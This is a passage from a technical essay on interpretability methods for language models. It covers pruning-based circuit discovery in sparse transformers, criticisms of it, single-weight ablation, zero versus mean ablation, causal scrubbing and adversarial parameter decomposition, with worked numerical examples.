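The bracket-counting circuit provides stronger evidence because Gao and colleagues used it to predict when the full model would go wrong. In this task, the model must close a flat list with one bracket and a nested list with two.

The embedding of an opening bracket writes to residual channels 759, 826 and 1711, the "bracket detectors". A value channel in layer 2 adds their signals together. Its attention head attends about equally to all the tokens so far, so it averages this sum over them and writes the result to channel 1249. The model uses that average as a measure of nesting depth. In layer 4, another head acts as a threshold and makes two closing brackets more likely only if the average is high enough.

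An average is a poor way to count. Suppose each opening bracket contributes 1 and the threshold is 0.06:

| Text | Opening brackets | Tokens | Average | Closing brackets predicted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flat list | 1 | 20 | 0.05 | One |
| Nested list | 2 | 20 | 0.10 | Two |
| Long nested list | 2 | 40 | 0.05 | One (wrong) |
| Flat list after a comment with a stray bracket | 2 | 20 | 0.10 | Two (wrong) |

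Gao and colleagues tried inputs like the last two, and the model made both mistakes. Dense models of similar capability also fail on long nested lists. If pruning had put together a solution that the full model doesn't use, that solution would be unlikely to predict the full model's errors on new kinds of input.

The explanation still leaves out 11 attention channels in layer 3 and 48 neurons in layer 7, which have another 1,217 edges between them. Layer 3 also writes to channel 1249, in almost the same pattern as layer 2. When Gao and colleagues set layer 3's contribution to zero, the loss on general code rose by 0.004. When they instead replaced it with a value calculated from layer 2's contribution, the loss rose by only 0.0007. They concluded that layer 3 mainly amplifies the signal from layer 2, so they dropped it from the circuit and scaled up layer 2 to compensate. They warn that such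 rescaling can hide superposition if the two nodes aren't redundant.

### Circuits that the model doesn't use

Drori repeated the pruning experiments on models trained on short stories, and the sparse models usually had smaller circuits than a dense one. But other researchers had found that switching off parts of a network with random weights can make it perform well on vision tasks. Pruning might likewise create a solution that wasn't there before, so Drori looked for signs of this.

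Pruning can find a small circuit even for a nonsense task. In the normal version of one task, the model reads a clause such as "when Rita went home," and has to continue with "she". Drori changed the correct answers to "when" after a female name and "is" after a male one. Pruning found a circuit of about 30 nodes that gave these answers with a loss below 0.05, or about 95% probability. The normal task needs about 10 nodes for a similar loss, so circuit size is some evidence of whether the model has learned the task, although 30 nodes would look like a respectable result for a real task.

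Drori also compared how the parts behave in a circuit and in the full model. In the full model, one attention head attends strongly from the last token to the name. In a circuit for the normal pronoun task, the same head attends equally to every token. This still works because the value channels the circuit keeps are active almost only at names, so an average over the whole sentence still contains the right information. Anyone who studied only the circuit would miss how the full model finds the name.

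Some nodes represent different things in the circuit than in the full model. One is negative at female names in the circuit and positive at male names in the full model. Another separates questions from statements in the circuit, but in the full model its value at the end of a sentence doesn't show whether the sentence was a question.

The clearest failure involves sentences with two people, such as "when Leo was at the store, Mia urged him", where the pronoun should match the first name. Drori pruned on sentences in which the two people had opposite genders, so the model could get the right answer either by matching the first person's gender or by choosing the opposite of the second's. The second rule always gives the wrong pronoun when both people have the same gender.

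Drori ran the pruning 100 times on a model with 3,072 residual channels, changing only the random starting point and the order of the data. The circuit reached the target loss in 77 runs, but on same-gender sentences many of these circuits gave the correct pronoun a probability close to zero, while the full model gave it 0.81. The full model must therefore rely largely on something better than the second rule. Pruning often kept only that rule, and which rule it kept varied by chance from run to run.

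#### Help from the normalization step

Part of the problem may be the rescaling just before the output. Suppose ten nodes each add 0.4 to the evidence for the correct token, and the model then divides the residual vector by its root mean square, which is 4. The evidence after rescaling is 1. If a circuit keeps only three of the ten nodes, they add 1.2. But removing most of the model also shrinks the vector, and if its root mean square falls to 1, the evidence after rescaling is 1.2, so the three nodes appear to account for all of the original evidence.

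To prevent this, Drori made the circuits use the full model's scaling factors, and the circuits became much larger. In the model with 3,072 channels, they also did better on same-gender sentences. In a smaller model with 1,024 channels they did worse, so fixing the scale doesn't make pruning reliable. The worse result surprised Drori and may be due to the choice of pruning settings.

#### How far the criticism goes

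These circuits differ from those of Gao and colleagues because Drori set the removed nodes to zero instead of to their averages. Zeroing gave smaller circuits in nearly every comparison. Drori now thinks averages might have given more faithful circuits, although even the simple pronoun task would then have needed about 100 nodes. The same failures could be less common in the original circuits, and the bracket-counting circuit passed a test on new inputs that many of Drori's circuits would have failed.

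Drori concludes that the pruning algorithm is flawed, which leaves open whether sparse training is a good idea. A better pruning method might still find smaller circuits in sparse models than in dense ones, but we can't use the 16-fold difference to decide this because it was measured with the algorithm Drori criticizes.

### Which objections apply to a single weight

Several of these failures are possible because pruning searches through so many subsets of nodes. A model with 10,000 nodes has more than 10⁸⁷ subsets of 30 nodes, and some may solve a task by accident. Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim sample a weight at random instead of searching for a set of weights that gives a good result. They search only through 100 descriptions of that weight, which they then test on new text.

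Removing a single weight also leaves the rest of the model in place. The attention heads still compute their attention patterns, and neurons receive almost all of their usual inputs, so each part is much less likely to change function. The normalization problem mostly disappears too, because the size of the residual vector barely changes. Removing a super weight, however, can disturb the entire network.

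Opposite-gender sentences couldn't distinguish between the two pronoun rules, so the failure appeared only on same-gender sentences. A collection of text may likewise be unable to distinguish between two descriptions of a weight. Suppose a weight matters at any verb that follows a quotation, and in the collection that verb is nearly always "said". A predicate for "said" would score almost as well as the correct one. The ten new slices come from the same collection, so they wouldn't reveal the error, but dialogue by an author who avoids "said" probably would.

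### When either of two weights is enough

Leaving the rest of the model intact also has a drawback, because another part may do the same job as the removed weight. Suppose two weights each deliver an input of 1 to a unit that switches on when its total input exceeds 0.5:

| Weights removed | Total input | Unit |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2 | On |
| First | 1 | On |
| Second | 1 | On |
| Both | 0 | Off |

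Removing either weight alone changes nothing, so each has a KL divergence and a ΔCE of zero. The unit needs at least one of them to work, but the study would put both in its lowest range of effects, together with weights that really do nothing.

The neurons in these models don't have such a hard threshold. With GELU, an input of 2 gives an activation of 1.95 and an input of 1 gives 0.84, so removing one of the two weights would more than halve the activation. But a later part of the network can act almost like a threshold. For example, if an attention head gives one token 99.9% of its attention, a moderately weaker signal for that token hardly changes the head's output.

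The three bracket detectors in the code model could hide one another's importance in this way. Suppose they contribute equally to the depth signal in the earlier example, which is 0.10 for a nested list of 20 tokens. Removing any one detector lowers the signal to 0.067, still above the threshold of 0.06, so the model closes the list correctly and each detector would look unnecessary when removed alone. Removing two lowers the signal to 0.033, and the model makes a mistake.

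Redundancy can also distort the description of a weight. In a nested list of 25 tokens, removing one detector lowers the signal from 0.08 to 0.053, which is too low for the model to answer correctly. With these numbers, removing a single detector causes a mistake only in nested lists of 23 to 33 tokens. The intact model already gets longer lists wrong. Someone who looked at where the removal causes mistakes might conclude that the weight detects medium-length lists, when it detects opening brackets.

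The real threshold is more gradual than this, and Gao and colleagues don't report the effect of removing the three detectors one at a time. The example also involves embedding and attention weights, which Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim's main results don't cover. Still, in this sparse model several channels do carry the same signal. Gao and colleagues acknowledge that their models often still spread a concept over several nodes, especially in more complex tasks, although much less than dense models do.

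Testing every pair of weights would reveal simple redundancy, but a model with 1.2 million nonzero weights has about 720 billion pairs. Testing the pairs within one neuron is more manageable, because the neuron with nine input weights has only 36 pairs and the speech-verb neuron with 86 has 3,655.

Removing weights in groups that have similar descriptions would take even less work. For instance, one could remove all six of the speech-verb neuron's activators at once and compare the effect with the sum of the six separate effects. If the joint effect were much larger, the remaining weights would be compensating when only one is removed.

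Braun and colleagues report such a comparison in their dense language model, whose weight matrices they split into simpler pieces. After "< u , v", the model gives the closing bracket ">" a probability of 0.547. They removed two pieces that contribute strongly to this prediction:

| Removed | Probability of ">" | Rise in cross-entropy if ">" is correct |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.547 | – |
| First piece | 0.158 | 1.24 |
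| Second piece | 0.243 | 0.81 |
| Both | 0.046 | 2.48 |

The separate effects add up to 2.05, and removing both pieces together does about 20% more damage than that. Each piece compensates slightly when the other is removed, but neither is close to fully redundant. This result comes from one prompt and involves pieces larger than single weights, so it doesn't show how common redundancy is.

### Setting a weight to zero or its contribution to the average

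What an ablation shows also depends on what replaces the missing part. Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim set a weight w to zero, so its contribution to the neuron, w·h, becomes zero everywhere. They could instead replace the contribution with its average, w·h̄, where h̄ is the average value of the channel. The neuron would then lose the information the weight carries, but its average input would stay the same. Gao and colleagues use this kind of replacement on whole nodes.

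The difference can be large if the channel's average is far from zero. Suppose the weight is 0.5, and the channel has one value at 95% of positions and a higher one at the remaining 5%, perhaps at import statements. Each cell gives the number for the common positions, then for the rare ones:

| Channel value | Contribution | Change if the weight is zero | Change if the contribution is average |
|---|---|---|---|
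| 2, 4 | 1, 2 | −1, −2 | +0.05, −0.95 |
| 0, 2 | 0, 1 | 0, −1 | +0.05, −0.95 |

The two channels carry the same information, since one is always exactly 2 higher than the other. Replacing each channel's contribution with its average gives the same result for both. Zeroing the contributions instead makes the first channel's weight seem to matter everywhere and the second's only in import statements.

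Zeroing therefore suits the code model. AbsTopK sets most of its channel values to zero, so many channels probably resemble the second row. Exact zeros are rare in Pythia-70m. If many of its channels resemble the first row, zeroing a weight would have effects throughout the text, and a predicate for the places where the channel is unusually high would recover only some of those effects.

Some of the gap between sparse and dense models could therefore come from setting removed channels to zero rather than to their averages. Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim report results only for zeroing, so the size of this effect is unknown. Repeating the test with averages would require almost no extra computation, because the pass that measures the original loss could also record them.

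Replacing a weight's contribution with its average can also fail to reveal that a neuron depends on it. If a channel has the same value at every position, the replacement changes nothing, although the neuron may depend on that constant input. Braun and colleagues found a piece of the last attention layer's output that seems to work this way in the "< u , v" prediction. Removing the other pieces of that output in their circuit lowers the probability of ">" only from 0.547 to 0.498, but removing this one practically destroys the prediction. They think it mainly sets the typical size of activations and doesn't do anything specific to brackets.

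Drori removed nodes one at a time and ranked them by how much the task loss rose. The pruned circuits left out many of the 20 most important nodes. The omitted nodes were often active almost everywhere and had no clear meaning, and Drori suspects that they keep activations in their normal range, as a constant would. Drori found such nodes both when replacing activations with zeros and when replacing them with averages, so using averages doesn't remove the problem entirely. A large effect from removing one part may come from this general support.

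A third option, activation patching, takes the replacement from a contrasting prompt. Gao and colleagues found that circuits scored better this way but left out important parts. In one of their tasks, a variable starts as either a set or a string, and the model must predict whether ".add" or "+=" follows its name. The two prompts in each pair use the same variable name. Swapping activations between them leaves the name unchanged, so the nodes that carry the name appear unnecessary, even though the model can't look up the right variable without them.

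### Causal scrubbing

Gao and colleagues write that full confidence in a circuit would require some form of causal scrubbing, a stricter test from earlier work. If two values of a node mean the same thing according to an explanation, swapping them should not harm performance. If a node is irrelevant under that explanation, replacing its value with any value it takes on ordinary text should not harm performance either.

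Their circuits don't fully meet either condition. Swapping values works in some tasks but not in others. In early experiments, replacing the values of irrelevant nodes with random draws disrupted circuits much more than replacing them with averages.

They defend replacing removed parts with their average values by arguing that an unnatural value should hurt performance much more often than it helps, so the method is unlikely to make circuits look better than they are. That is plausible for removals chosen at random, but pruning selects removals for their effect on the task, so it can find the rare ones that help. Braun and colleagues report that circuits from a similar kind of search often do much better on the task than the original model, with nearly 100% accuracy.

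One could adapt causal scrubbing to test a predicate. The original test restores the weight's own channel value wherever the predicate is true, without checking whether those positions have anything else in common. If a channel is +3 at "import" and −3 at "from", and the predicate is true at both, restoring those values recovers the weight's full effect at both words, even though it pushes the neuron in opposite directions.

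A scrubbing test would swap the values so that the weight read −3 at "import" and +3 at "from". If the predictions got much worse, the predicate would be combining two different uses of the weight into one. The test would also catch predicates that pass by listing unrelated triggers, provided the weight does something different at each trigger.

The second condition, in its original form, is too strict for this purpose. At an ordinary word, the channel might be 0, and replacing that with a randomly drawn value would sometimes insert the +3 that belongs to "import". This could change the predictions even if the predicate were perfectly accurate. Drawing the replacement from other positions where the predicate is false would be fairer.

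### Removing parts in any combination

Removing parts one at a time and removing them all at once can each miss something. Suppose A and B are two parts of a model:

| | Remove A | Remove B | Remove both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Either one is enough | No change | No change | Change |
| They cancel each other | Change | Change | No change |

Single ablations miss the first case, and removing everything outside a circuit at once can miss the second. A test has to remove parts in different combinations to catch both.

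Braun and colleagues built this requirement into their method, adversarial parameter decomposition. Each piece of the decomposition is a rank-one matrix, which reads one fixed combination of inputs and writes to one fixed combination of outputs. A single weight is the simplest example, since it reads from one channel and writes to one neuron.

For every token position, a second network gives each piece an importance g between 0 and 1. The method then multiplies the piece by any number m from g to 1, so a piece with an importance of 1 stays unchanged, while one with an importance of 0 can be kept, removed or partly reduced. The model's predictions should stay close to the original for every combination of m values in these ranges.

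Trying every combination is impossible, so Braun and colleagues train with two kinds of sample. Stochastic ablation uses random numbers. Adversarial ablation uses an optimizer to adjust the numbers until the KL divergence from the original predictions is as large as it can make it. *Paper Summary*, a shorter account from Goodfire, the company behind the work, calls this a stress test of both the pieces and the network that rates their importance.

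If either of two pieces is enough on its own, the method has to keep at least one, because if it rated both as unimportant, one of the permitted combinations would remove both. The choice of which to keep may be arbitrary. If two pieces cancel each other out, the method has to keep both, because otherwise one of the combinations would remove only one of them.

#### Six pieces or 150

A small example shows how much the choice of test matters. Given "The princess lost", the model predicts "her" with a probability of 0.586. Braun and colleagues searched for the pieces responsible in two ways. When they only required the prediction to survive the removal of all the other pieces, they found a circuit of six pieces. When they also required it to survive random and adversarial combinations, they found 150. This is how the two circuits did under each test:

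| Pieces in the circuit | All others removed | Others partly removed at random | Others removed adversarially |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 0.895 | 0.969 | below 0.0005 |
| 150 | 1.000 | 0.999 | 0.443 |

Four of the six pieces carry the information that a princess is female to the word "lost", and the other two respond to the verb by making a pronoun more likely. The six also work on "The lady lost", which wasn't part of the search. But they give "her" a much higher probability than the full model does, because they leave out the pathways that favour other words. When an adversary can restore some of those pathways, that probability falls sharply. The 150 pieces don't account for everything either, since their probability also falls under adversarial removal.

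In the bracket example, Braun and colleagues removed the relevant output of one attention layer. In the full model, the probability of ">" fell from 0.547 to 0.015. In the circuit, which is the model with all the unimportant pieces removed, the probability stayed at almost exactly 1. Someone studying only the circuit would conclude that this layer doesn't matter, even though the full model's prediction depends on it.

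These results support Drori's criticism with a different method and a dense model. They suggest that the main problem is how researchers choose and remove parts, and that it isn't specific to sparse transformers.

#### Limits of adversarial tests

The decomposition as a whole is only partly successful. Braun and colleagues found about 10,000 active pieces, of which an average of 205 are important at any one position. Keeping only the pieces whose importance is above zero raises the loss from the original model's 2.71 to 2.94. This is a substantial increase, since the original model had already reached a loss of 2.94 after about 12% of its training.

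Adversarial ablation does far more damage, depending on how long the optimizer searches:

| Optimization steps | KL divergence from the original model |
|---|---|
| 20 | 0.83 |
| 40 | 1.35 |
| 80 | 3.84 |
| 160 | 25.3 |
| 320 | 40.2 |

It is unclear how much this failure should count against the decomposition. With enough freedom, an adversary can combine many tiny, accidental effects into a large one, even if the explanation is essentially right. Braun and colleagues have no firm answer on how much robustness to require, but they suggest testing against the combinations of removals that someone would realistically make when studying or editing the model.

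Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim score each weight while every other weight is intact. A realistic way to test the weights in combination is to take all those that passed and, at the same time, set each to zero wherever its own predicate is false. If the descriptions are complete, the model should lose little accuracy. A large rise in loss would mean that the weights matter together in places where none of them seems to matter alone. An adversarial version would choose which weights to reduce, at which of those positions, and by how much. It would need limits on the adversary's freedom, but it could find redundancy without testing 720 billion pairs.
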